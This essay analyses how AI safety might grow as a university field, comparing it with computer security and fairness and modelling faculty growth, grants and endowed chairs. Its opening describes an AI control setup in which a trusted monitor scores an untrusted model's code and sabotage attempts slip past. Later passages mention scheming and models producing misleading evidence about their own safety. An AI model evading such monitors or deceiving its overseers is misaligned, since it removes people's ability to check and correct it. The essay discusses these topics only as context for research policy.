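Security groups can take up some AI safety research without changing their methods. A large share of the papers submitted to security conferences are already about attacks on models. Control also resembles a problem security researchers know well, that of an employee with legitimate access who may be working against the company.

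Suppose a company writes software with a powerful model that it doesn't fully trust. A weaker, trusted model monitors the code by giving each piece a suspicion score, and engineers inspect the most suspicious 1%. If 60% of deliberate sabotage falls in that 1% and the engineers recognize it, a single attempt has a 40% chance of getting through. Three independent attempts would all get through 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Control researchers then train a model to fool the monitor, much as a security team attacks its own network to find the gaps.

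Security groups seem less likely to host research on why training gives a model one aim and not another, which draws on machine learning, statistics and, in the case of Bergemann and Morris, economics. They probably host much of the robustness work, some of the control work and little of the rest, but conference topics and one university's advertisements are too little evidence to establish the proportions.

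The overlap with security could still help safety researchers get jobs. Departments advertised about 123 security posts for 2026, and a safety researcher with papers at NDSS could apply for many of them. Governments have also moved toward the "security" label. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, but it later created a fund for alignment.

AI safety researchers have a less comfortable relationship with fairness researchers. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, partly because of the risk of losing control of them. Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected the harm AI was already doing. Safety researchers can answer that preparing for future dangers doesn't require ignoring present ones, but the two groups compete for attention,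 and sometimes for money and jobs.

AI safety and algorithmic fairness also have much in common. More than a third of the papers at FAccT in 2026 dealt with evaluation, and safety researchers too need to know whether a test measures what it claims to. IASEAI put both "safe" and "ethical" in its name. In the United States, however, the administration that named interpretability and control as priorities also cut grants for work on diversity, so a researcher applying for federal money has a reason to keep safety and fairness apart.

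### The three fields compared

The table's scores for security cover the years after 2001, when the field gained most of its professors. The scores for fairness cover 2014 to 2022, and those for AI safety cover 2026. A question mark means that the evidence for a score is weak.

| Condition | Computer security | Algorithmic fairness | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors who can switch | Partial (?): many applied for grants, but few had training | Strong: machine learning, theory, statistics and law | Strong (?): clear examples, no count |
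| Recognized venue | Strong: four leading conferences by 1993 | Strong: FAccT from 2018 | Partial (?): good general conferences, young specialist ones |
| Steady grants open to newcomers | Partial: long-running NSF funding, but few winners | Partial: steady for theory, short elsewhere | Partial: open and large, but short and dependent on one funder |
| Problems that yield publishable results | Strong: a growing range of topics | Strong: theorems and public data | Partial: strong for today's models, weak for future ones |
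| Employers and students who want the training | Strong: courses led to jobs | Weak (?): ethics courses created few posts | Partial (?): keen employers, but a small job market |
| Public client | Strong: military and civilian agencies | Weak: grants, but no agency that depended on the work | Partial: Britain is established, AI Forge is just starting |
| Access to the systems studied | Partial: companies kept attack data closed | Partial: public court data, closed commercial software | Weak (?): downloadable models, limited access to the best ones |

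## How many years would a similar path take AI safety?

AI safety could double its number of professors in six or seven years if it gained converts and outside hires equal to a tenth of its existing professors each year. If it relied only on its own doctoral students, doubling could take more than forty years. Both figures come from a simple model with rough inputs, but better inputs would be unlikely to close a gap this large.

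### Three fields on one clock

The table counts years from each field's first regular meeting. Several dates are judgments.

| Step | Computer security | Algorithmic fairness | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| First meeting | 1980 | 2014 | 2023 (judgment) |
| First posts for the subject | 1990s (judgment), year 10 to 20 | 2017, year 3 | By 2026 (judgment), year 3 |
| Several professors trained in the field | By 1997 (judgment), year 17 | By 2022, year 8 | Probably some, but no count |
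| Place in ordinary hiring plans | By 2015, year 35 | Not yet | Not yet |

For security, the 1997 date is when Spafford counted three recent graduates of the main centers in academic careers. A few people had gone into academia much earlier, including Dorothy Denning, who was teaching at Purdue before the first symposium. The 2015 date is the latest possible one, because security was already near the top when Wills began counting job advertisements that season.

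Of the three fields, AI safety has the most debatable starting date. The NSF opened its grant program and the SaTML conference first met in 2023. But a few dozen people already worked full time on the subject in 2017, and counting from then would make the field look slower.

At the pace of algorithmic fairness, AI safety would have several professors who trained in the field by about 2031. Computer security took 35 years to enter ordinary hiring plans, and at that pace AI safety would do so in 2058. The 2058 date is probably too pessimistic, since hardly anyone funded civilian security research for much of those 35 years. Security reached that point by 2015, only about eleven years after the NSF's Cyber Trust program began. Eleven years from 2023 would be 2034, although the NSF has since archived its AI safety program.

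AI safety may also enter hiring plans as part of another subject. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assistant, Associate, Full Professor (Tenured/Tenure-Track) in Computer Science* lists security as a kind of systems research, alongside databases and networking. The University of Texas at Arlington wanted security researchers for fall 2026 who study problems caused by generative AI, as some safety researchers do. Johns Hopkins's Whiting School of Engineering has been hiring for several cross-departmental groups, including one on the security and safety of autonomous systems. The school had already made 22 tenure-track hires in AI, so one or two safety researchers would not have to displace anyone.

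Universities can move fast when administrators like a subject. *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) reports that more than a dozen philosophy departments announced tenure-track searches focused on AI in the first weeks of fall 2026. Joshua Thurow, who chairs a department in San Antonio, said that many departments struggle to get hires approved and propose AI because administrators are excited about it. Most of these posts probably concern minds, knowledge or ethics in general, and few of the hires will work mainly on AI safety.

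### A simple model

A field's yearly growth, as a share of its current professors, is roughly:

growth = (doctorates per professor × share of graduates who become professors in the field) + conversions and outside hires − departures

With CRA's figures for 2025, the part in brackets comes to 14.5% a year, which is 0.45 doctorates per professor multiplied by the 32.2% of graduates with known jobs who went into academia. To double in five years, a field has to grow by 14.9% a year. So even if every graduate who entered academia became a professor in the field, and no professor left, the field would fall just short of doubling in that time.

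The first input is fairly solid. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Demographics*, departments reported 4,791 tenured and tenure-track professors for 2025. The survey also counted 2,198 doctorates, or 0.46 per professor, although the two totals don't cover exactly the same departments.

The second input is much too high for this purpose, because "academia" includes postdocs and teaching jobs. It also leaves out 578 graduates whose jobs CRA could not establish. If none of them went into academia, the share would be 23%. The share also varies from year to year. In the departments that CRA follows over time, it fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025.

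A share of 10% is a more realistic assumption. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (Roy, Velasco and Edwards, 2024) estimated that about 12% of computer science doctoral graduates could expect a tenure-track post in 2018–2021. It assumed that a professor's career lasts 20 years and that the number of posts stays constant, so a professor who trains eight doctoral graduates leaves one vacancy for them to compete for. At the 2025 rate of 0.45 graduates per professor per year, there would be nine graduates for each vacancy, or a chance of 11%. Some of those who succeed will work on another subject, which lowers the share a little further. The share could exceed 10% in a field with many new posts.

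The 3% annual departure rate is also an assumption, but CRA's figures roughly support it. Departments reported losing 267 people in 2025, of whom 101 took academic posts elsewhere and so may have stayed in their field. The other 166 are about 3% of the 5,556 faculty, researchers and postdocs at a similar set of departments. The consultancy EAB quotes a higher turnover of 6.3% among tenure-track faculty in all subjects in 2024, but turnover normally includes moves between universities.

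| Share who become professors in the field | Departures | Conversions and outside hires | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32.2% | 0% | 0% | 14.5% | 5.1 |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 1.5% | 47 |
| 10% | 3% | 5% | 6.5% | 11 |
| 10% | 3% | 10% | 11.5% | 6.4 |
| 10% | 3% | 13.4% | 14.9% | 5 |

Suppose a field has 100 professors and wants 200 in five years. Under the assumptions in the last row, about 20 professors would leave, so the field would need to hire about 120. Its own graduates would fill about 30 of those posts, and the other 90 would go to people who switch from other subjects or come from jobs outside universities. To fill every post itself, the field would have to turn 40% of its graduates into its own professors, which is more than the share of computing graduates who took academic jobs of any kind in 2025.

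The rough estimate is that there are 90 to 170 AI safety professors, on a narrow definition. At the midpoint of 130, growing 10% a year means adding 13 professors in the first year. Another year of grants on the scale of the 87 projects behind that estimate would supply them if about one project in seven brought in a professor who stayed.

The model leaves out the number of available posts. *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors* (Ghaffarzadegan and Xu, 2018) uses a more detailed model in which universities can hire only when someone leaves or they add a post. In that kind of model, training more students achieves little if departments have no vacancies. Conversion avoids this problem because the professor already has a post.

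### The wait for new doctorates

Another reason the first row of the table is optimistic is that it treats this year's graduates as the product of this year's professors. Miller and Smith report in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* that most doctorates take five to six years. A field that doubles every five years had only 44% of its present professors six years ago, so fewer professors were available to take on the students who are graduating now.

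With a six-year delay, the growth rate g has to satisfy

g = 0.145 / (1 + g)⁶

The solution is growth of about 8.8% a year, so the number of faculty would double in a little over eight years instead of five. This still assumes that no professors leave and that every academic graduate becomes a professor in the field.

Becoming a professor usually takes longer than finishing a doctorate. Of the new assistant professors whose previous position departments reported to CRA for 2025, 38% came from a recent postdoc, 34% from another university, and 17% straight from a doctorate. Someone who starts a doctorate in fall 2027 would finish in 2032 or 2033, perhaps become a professor around 2034, and graduate their first doctoral student in about 2040.

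The number of new computer science doctoral students also fell 15% in 2025, which CRA expects to reduce the number of graduates in the early 2030s. If AI safety lost the same share of its students, growth in the second row of the table would drop from 1.5% to 0.8% a year, and doubling would take over eighty years. Small changes in the inputs would change that doubling time a great deal, so the exact number means little, but the field would barely be growing.

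The 2025 decline came despite growing interest in computing doctorates. At the departments that CRA follows, international applications rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, and domestic ones from 4,444 to 6,419. For fall 2026, Miller and Smith report that 55 large research universities accepted 15% fewer doctoral applicants across all subjects than the year before. International applications fell by 21%, while domestic ones rose by 3%.

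Miller and Smith blame uncertain federal funding for much of the decline. They work for the Association of American Universities, which lobbies for that funding, but their explanation is plausible. Some universities now let a department admit a doctoral student only if it can show it has the money. A private funder could therefore add doctoral places, at least where a professor has good applicants but no grant. The funder would have to promise money for five or six years, but most AI safety grants last three years or less.

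### Can grants persuade professors to switch?

Conversion matters most in the model, but research suggests that it is expensive. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied how biomedical researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for work on particular topics. It found that getting a scientist to move even to a slightly different topic took substantial funding.

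*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that scientists' earlier work affected whether they applied for a grant far more than the grant's size did. Scientists whose work was among the closest 1% to the advertised topic were much more likely to apply, and the effect was about 100 times as large as for those at the 80th percentile. This suggests that a funder will attract more researchers to AI safety by describing its problems in ways that suit those whose work is already close than by offering larger grants to those whose work is distant. The paper also found that the extra cost may be worth paying, because the scientists who pursued these targeted grants tended to be more productive.

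Switching fields can also hurt the researcher. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* that papers tend to have less impact the further their authors move from their earlier work. The penalty appeared across fields, career stages and sources of funding. An assistant professor who switches to AI safety three years before a tenure review therefore takes a real risk.

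But keeping to one topic also has drawbacks when a field changes quickly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) looks at machine learning researchers after 2013, when deep learning took over. Those who kept to their old directions published more papers but with less impact, and the loss of impact grew gradually over the decade. These are correlations, and researchers who changed direction may have differed in other ways. Still, a machine learning professor whose current topic is going out of fashion may lose little by moving to AI safety.

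Career stage also seems to matter. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, the most productive scientists changed topics less than average during their first twelve years and more than average later. This doesn't prove that early switching is harmful, since it may be a symptom of trouble, such as an unproductive first topic. But the pattern fits how academic jobs work, because a tenured professor can spend two slow years learning a subject without risking their job.

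The best candidates for conversion grants are probably tenured researchers in nearby parts of machine learning, security, statistics and theory. The Lilly Endowment took this approach with small grants at Purdue and had some success, though some recipients returned to their old subjects once they had the money. A funder could make part of the grant depend on a student starting a thesis in the new field, because a professor with a student halfway through a doctorate has a good reason to continue.

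States can also bring together people who already have jobs. In November 2026 New York named Jeannette Wing, Columbia's executive vice president for research, as interim co-director of a new AI research center at Binghamton University. The center will involve more than 80 researchers working on AI safety and security, according to *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety* (Keswani, 2026). If they were all professors who made AI safety their main subject, the center would increase the field by more than half. Most will probably have a looser connection, like many of the affiliates of Purdue's security center.

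### Awards, chairs and posts off the tenure track

One option is an award like the one Spafford proposed in 1997, which new graduates could use only in a tenure-track post. Students would win it before graduating and would have to stay in the post for a minimum number of years. The award would pay for their first research, so a department would spend less to hire them. Federal security programs did not test the idea in this form, so there is no direct evidence that it works. It does address a real weakness in hiring, since candidates often turn down departments' offers. An award could bring an AI safety graduate into a post in about a year, but only once there are graduates to receive it.

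An endowed chair is a professorship supported by the income from a donation. It lasts longer than any grant, and a donor can require the university to keep it in one subject, which would stop the department from hiring in another area when the professor leaves. But chairs are expensive. A Penn State graduate committed $3 million in their will for a professorship in finance, and another $250,000 over five years so that it could start early (Cropp, 2026, *New professorship to fuel research at the intersection of finance and AI*). For $3 million, Schmidt Sciences could fund about eight projects of the size it chose in 2025.

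The Penn State chair went to an associate professor who seems to have been on the faculty already. Chairs often give an existing professor a title and research money without adding anyone to the department, so a donor who wants another AI safety professor has to ask for a new post. If a university spends 4% of an endowment each year, $3 million provides $120,000 a year, which probably would not cover a senior computer scientist's salary and benefits, so the university would have to pay the rest.

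Even so, Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, could endow enough chairs to change the field. The estimated $400 million it gave for AI safety in 2025 would endow about 130, roughly the number of professors the field has now on the narrow definition. But that would leave nothing for other work, and there may not be 130 good candidates. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* warns universities against competing with technology companies on pay for famous researchers. It recommends supporting junior researchers instead, because they have few resources.

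Joint posts with company laboratories could give professors access to unreleased models and a higher salary. The evidence is limited to a few careers and is discouraging for universities. The fairness researchers Barocas and Chouldechova both left professorships for Microsoft. Cameron Buckner, who holds a chair in the philosophy of AI at the University of Florida, told Palmer that technology companies had hired half of his friends in the field. A joint post might keep some researchers teaching, or it might make leaving easier. Posts shared with a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute could offer similar access without tying the professor to a company.

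Universities can fill research posts off the tenure track more easily. In 2025, departments hired 36 researchers and 122 postdocs, more than the 31 and 106 they had planned, according to CRA. A grant can pay for such a post directly, and the other professors usually don't have to give up a permanent one. Jobs off the tenure track have become normal across American universities. Higher Ed Dive cites an analysis in which the share of faculty in full-time tenured or tenure-track positions fell from 53% in 1987 to 32% in 2023.

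In computing, however, most permanent research jobs are still on the tenure track. The Computing Research Association counts only 287 researchers, or one for every 17 professors. These researchers usually have to leave when their grant ends, and may not be allowed to supervise doctoral students alone. For AI safety, these posts seem most useful as temporary jobs for people who would otherwise join a company while they wait for a faculty job.

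### What if a decade is too long?

People who expect AI to become dangerous in the next few years could object that producing new professors takes too long. A student who starts training in 2027 may become a professor in about 2034. If companies build the systems that matter most by 2030, this person will arrive after the important decisions. In that case, the money would have done more good paying experienced people to work on the problem now, at a nonprofit, a company or a government institute.

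A second version of the objection is that if AI systems can soon do most of a doctoral student's work, a shortage of trained people will no longer limit research. A field that spends ten years training people would be solving a problem that has disappeared. Universities might even hire fewer professors if AI lets each one do more.

Both objections are serious, but they depend on dates that nobody knows. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 60% chance that work done after 2032 will come too late. New professors will do most of their work after 2032, so training them helps in only 40% of cases. To be the better choice, training has to do more than two and a half times as much good in those cases as the same money would do if spent on useful work today. That is possible, because a university may pay a professor's salary for thirty years after a grant helps train them. At a 90% chance of being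 too late, training would have to do more than ten times as much good, which makes the case for it much weaker.

Doctoral students may publish useful work in their second or third year, so part of the benefit would come by 2030 even if their later careers come too late. Postdocs and research staff could also contribute by then, since they can start as soon as there is money to hire them.

When AI systems do safety research, someone will still need to check their work. Safety research is unusually hard to hand over to AI, because a system that pursues the wrong aims might produce misleading evidence about its own safety. People with no stake in the company that built the system would be valuable checkers, and tenured professors are among the few who could criticize a company without risking their jobs. But more professors would not help much without better access to companies' systems.

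Automation could also reduce the supply of professors while speeding up research. A professor who can spend a grant on either a student or AI systems may choose the systems and get more papers for the money. The field would then publish more each year but train fewer people who could later judge whether the papers were right. Funders could prevent some of this by setting aside money that professors may spend only on students.

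These objections apply much less to converting existing professors than to training new ones. A tenured machine learning professor who switches to AI safety in 2027 could have results by 2028 and could advise a government or check a company's claims soon afterwards. If AI develops more slowly than expected, the professor will still be there to supervise students in the 2030s. The objections are strongest against endowing new posts for people who have not started a doctorate.

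## Would AI safety keep its questions once universities adopted it?

Recruiting existing professors is the fastest way to enlarge AI safety, but they have their own preferences about which problems to study, and their colleagues judge them by their publications. Some safety researchers worry that universities would adopt the field's name and take its money but work on easier problems. Universities probably would shift the average paper toward problems that yield results soon. That does harm only if fewer people end up working on the hard problems, and in security and fairness the range of topics mostly widened as the fields grew.

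### The argument for drift

Universities reward citations, which gives an assistant professor some reason to join a growing topic and leave others to open new ones. In computer security, Demir and colleagues estimate that publishing at a top-ranked conference adds about 65 citations to a paper, and that moving from the fastest-fading topic to the fastest-rising one adds about 17. The first papers on a new topic also usually get fewer citations than the follow-ups. But the average paper has 100 citations, so 17 more is a modest gain.

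The next premise is that the most important safety problems may not produce papers soon. A commenter made this point in reply to *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 forum post by a doctoral student in Amsterdam. The commenter wrote that papers at AI conferences usually have to show that a method works or explain something already observed. A student can do either with today's chatbots, but the commenter could not see how anyone would publish enough for a dissertation on aligning a fully autonomous system with the interests of all humans.

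In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), independent researcher John Wentworth uses two invented newcomers to show how the field can fill with people working on easier problems. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob picks an easier problem, produces some small results and keeps his funding. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest.

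But Alice and Bob aren't professors; they live on short grants and training programs. Wentworth blames the student clubs of effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much of AI safety's funding, for recruiting the wrong people. Research at companies may have drifted too. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers helped three leading AI companies make their systems more capable, until the distinction between alignment and capabilities work lost most of its meaning. If these critics are right, keeping the field out of universities would not protect its questions. A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay thought much of what he complains about is sensible, because people should work on problems where they can make progress.

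Machine learning offers a better test of whether researchers settle on convenient problems. For over a decade, researchers in the field have studied how small changes to an image can make a program misclassify it. In one standard version, an attacker may change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The limit makes methods easy to compare, but real attackers don't have to respect it. Ian Goodfellow, a pioneer of this research, acknowledged in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that most of it used this "toy game". He compared the game to the fruit flies used in genetics, useful for basic research but irrelevant to most practical purposes.

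Even the toy game remains largely unsolved, according to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, but they are more worried about the work that followed, in which many researchers study whether language models give harmful answers. Nobody can define "harmful" precisely, so it is harder to tell whether a defense works, and they warn that another decade may pass without meaningful progress. Moving to a more realistic problem made progress harder to measure, a drawback that critics of toy problems tend not to mention.

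### What would a university do with a safety chair?

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a 2022 forum post, argued for academic careers, saying that academic standards force people to make concrete advances and help separate knowledge from quackery. One critic agreed that professors should do more safety research but objected to endowing a professorship. The critic suspected that a university would take the money, spend it on whatever its professors would have done anyway, and mention "AGI safety" in its press releases. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most tasks.) The critic preferred to fund a project led by a specific professor, which a donor can judge on its merits.

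A donor can try to prevent this by attaching conditions. Sherlock Hibbs, an investment banker, left the University of Missouri $5 million for six chairs and professorships in its business school. Each holder had to be a "dedicated and articulate disciple" of the Austrian school of economics, which favours free markets. Every four years the university had to certify to Hillsdale College, a private college in Michigan, that the holders qualified. If it failed to, the legal presumption would be that the money should go to Hillsdale.

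Hillsdale sued in 2017, claiming that Missouri had spent several million dollars over fifteen years on people who were not Austrian economists. Missouri said it had focused on Austrian ideas compatible with the school's teaching. The state's supreme court decided only which county should hear the case, and the two sides then settled (Foley & Lardner, *Litigating Donor Intent*). Missouri's spokesman told reporters that the colleges had "agreed to disagree" (Associated Press, 2019). Hillsdale took half of an endowment that had grown to about $9.2 million, and Missouri kept the rest, free of Hillsdale's oversight.

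Hibbs's gift had precise wording, regular checks and a rival with a financial reason to enforce the terms. Missouri still ended up with about $4.6 million, nearly the size of the original gift, and no court ever ruled on whether its professors qualified. This is only one case, and it may not be typical, because restricted chairs that work as intended don't end in lawsuits. Hibbs also required professors to hold a belief, which a university has good reasons to resist, while a safety donor would require them to study a subject. But a subject requirement is easier to meet without doing the work the donor intended. A professor who studies how self-driving cars detect pedestrians works on AI safety in an ordinary sense of the words, so a donor worried about systems with the wrong aims would have little basis for a lawsuit.

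### The case for universities

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher now at the University of Montreal, accepted a post at Cambridge and soon afterwards explained in *AI x-risk reduction* (2021) why he preferred to work at a university. He expected more job security and more freedom to campaign for rules that would threaten technology companies' business. He also estimated that a professor could produce about ten new researchers in five years, and someone in industry about three.

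Ten is a high figure. At the median American rate, a computing professor graduates about two doctoral students in five years, so Krueger presumably expected an unusually large group or counted people still in training. He did build a large group. *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination* says that he had seven doctoral students and tried to let them direct their own research. That is a good way to train independent researchers, but it would not suit a funder who wanted all seven to work on one neglected problem.

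The freedom to criticise is easier to document. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee says that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people took on. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.) Some of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also doubted the rigour and neutrality of company research. Stephen Casper, an incoming tenure-track professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told the interviewer Liron Shapira that he would prefer less research on alignment, a view that would be awkward to express on a company's alignment team.

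Communications of the ACM also argues that company researchers often can't speak freely about their employers' products, and mentions Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left Google DeepMind in March 2025. His example does little to support the case for universities, though, because his paper with Rando and colleagues lists his affiliation as Anthropic, another AI company.

Universities should also be able to wait longer for results than companies can. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that universities are, in principle, the right place for questions too speculative or long-term to appeal to shareholders. In practice, short grants and tenure reviews push most academics toward quicker results, and only tenured professors who can work without much grant money can wait a long time.

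Another benefit is criticism from people outside a close-knit community. Transformer cites researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with claims from about fifty years ago that apes had learned language. They argue that the ape researchers read too much into their evidence, and that safety researchers who know each other well and expect the worst could do the same.

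Outside scepticism could also lead the field to drop its questions, independently of publishing. Academics interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described a sceptical culture, formed by decades of unfulfilled promises about AI and by peer review that rewards criticism. People at leading AI companies said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. If a department's professors doubt that AI will ever become very dangerous, they may drop the question because they find it uninteresting, and see this as good judgment.

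### Do researchers need to share the field's aims?

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Leech counted academics in related areas and applied a large discount because most of them were not trying to prevent disasters. Their contribution still looked large because there were so many of them.

Critics thought the discount was too small. One guessed that people deliberately working on safety had produced about 70% of the value. Leech had listed nine useful academic results from two decades, but this critic thought two results from dedicated researchers in the previous year were more important. Leech replied that the nine were only examples he had come across. Another commenter thought that a lack of interest in the field's aims might reduce the useful work by 10% or by 98%.

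Either side of the argument could be right within this range. Suppose 1,000 academics work on related topics and 50 people work on safety deliberately. If the academics' work is worth 80% less per person, together they contribute as much as 200 dedicated researchers, or four times the existing effort. If it is worth 98% less, they contribute as much as 20. Nobody has measured how much less it is worth, and doing so would require agreement on which results matter.

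The history of computer security suggests a way to reduce the risk that AI safety's questions would change. Mike Atallah took up Eugene Spafford's log-searching problem because it interested him as an algorithms expert. People with other aims can be very useful when someone who understands the need has stated the problem well. Participants in the 2022 forum debate proposed a similar arrangement, in which safety researchers would write the problems and academics would solve them. This would be difficult for some of the hardest safety problems, because most of the work is in stating them precisely.

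### Did security and fairness lose their questions?

Security research came to cover more topics, but civilian money can't have started the change. Demir and colleagues found 79 topics in papers from 1980 to 2003, 99 in the following decade and 100 since then. The NSF's Cyber Trust program began only in fiscal year 2004, and the military's old interests had started to lose ground before that. Trusted systems, information flow control and secure databases grew fastest between 1980 and 1991. From 1992 to 2003, intrusion detection grew fastest, while information flow control and secure databases were among the topics losing the most ground. The spread of the Internet is a likelier cause than any grant program. Part of the increase in topics also reflects the larger number of papers.

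The early questions survived but received a smaller share of the attention. Information flow, which Dorothy Denning studied in the 1970s, accounts for 205 papers in the sample, although the topic was shrinking again by 2023. Access control was the most popular topic in 1981 and again in 2007. No topic now dominates. The largest in 2023, attacks that exploit side effects of how processors work, had 78 papers, about 5% of that year's total.

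Fairness is a more mixed case. Its conference broadened from an early focus on comparing outcomes between groups, and by 2026 about a quarter of its papers dealt with people's experiences of AI systems. But the conference's critics had asked for the people affected to be given a say, which studying them does not do. Fairness papers at machine learning and theory conferences may also be narrower, and the fairness conference's figures don't include them.

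Neither precedent is fully reassuring, because both fields studied existing problems, and the people affected could correct the researchers. If security professors ignored real attacks, banks and software companies would notice, and people whom courts had misjudged could challenge researchers who defended a risk score. Some of the central questions in AI safety concern future systems, so researchers could spend years on a more convenient question before anyone had the evidence to show that it was the wrong one.

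### Telling drift from growth

The share of researchers working on the hard problems is a misleading measure, because it can fall while their number rises. In this invented example, the field quadruples in size.

| | All researchers | Working on the hard problems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Healthy growth | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Drift | 400 | 20 | 5% |

The field's founders might be unhappy in either case, since most of their new colleagues would be working on other problems. But in the healthy case, 50% more people would be working on the problems the founders care about.

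Whether a field has drifted also depends on why people left a topic. Security papers on TLS certificates, which let a browser check that it has reached the right website, have declined since 2014. Demir and colleagues think this is because the research matured into engineering standards. A safety question could fade because researchers showed that it rested on a mistake. But it would be drift if students dropped a question because reviewers kept rejecting papers on it or because their grants ran out.

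Relabelled work is easier to check for. Someone could compare the papers that professors on the 87 projects funded by the Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences published in the three years before and after their grants. If only the introductions had changed, the critic's objection to endowed chairs would apply to grants too.

### What could funders and departments do?

Research on American biomedical grants found that a narrow call for proposals changes what people work on, but at a price. The wording of a call also matters a great deal. The terms of the NSF's fairness program favoured computer scientists, and Spafford lost his DARPA grant over a promise he thought impossible to keep. A safety funder would probably do better to describe the problem precisely, leave the method open and accept a careful account of why an approach failed.

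Panels that include safety specialists should be better at spotting work that has merely been relabelled as safety. But specialists follow fashions too, and the reviewer who objected to Spafford's Tripwire because it already worked was presumably a security expert. Fairness researchers tried something similar in 2020, when their conference had a separate committee for legal papers, but law's share of the papers seems to have stayed about the same.

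Prizes for neglected problems pay only after the work is done. If one entrant in twenty wins $500,000, the average entrant gets $25,000, which is too little and comes years too late to support a doctoral student. A prize might attract a tenured professor, who already has a salary. Neither security nor fairness offers a real test of such prizes.

In the 2023 forum discussion, one commenter suggested that safety funders refuse projects that could easily win an ordinary academic grant and look for unfashionable ones. This is a sensible way to avoid paying for work that would happen anyway, but it is untested and could hurt assistant professors, whose tenure committees may also prefer fashionable topics. Funders could reserve such grants for tenured professors, or make them long enough to cover a whole doctorate so that a student has time for a slow start.

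Donors who want a chair to stay on its subject could pay for it a few years at a time, since Hibbs's case suggests they have little control once the university has the money. But a professor who needs the donor's approval every few years loses much of the independence that made a university attractive.
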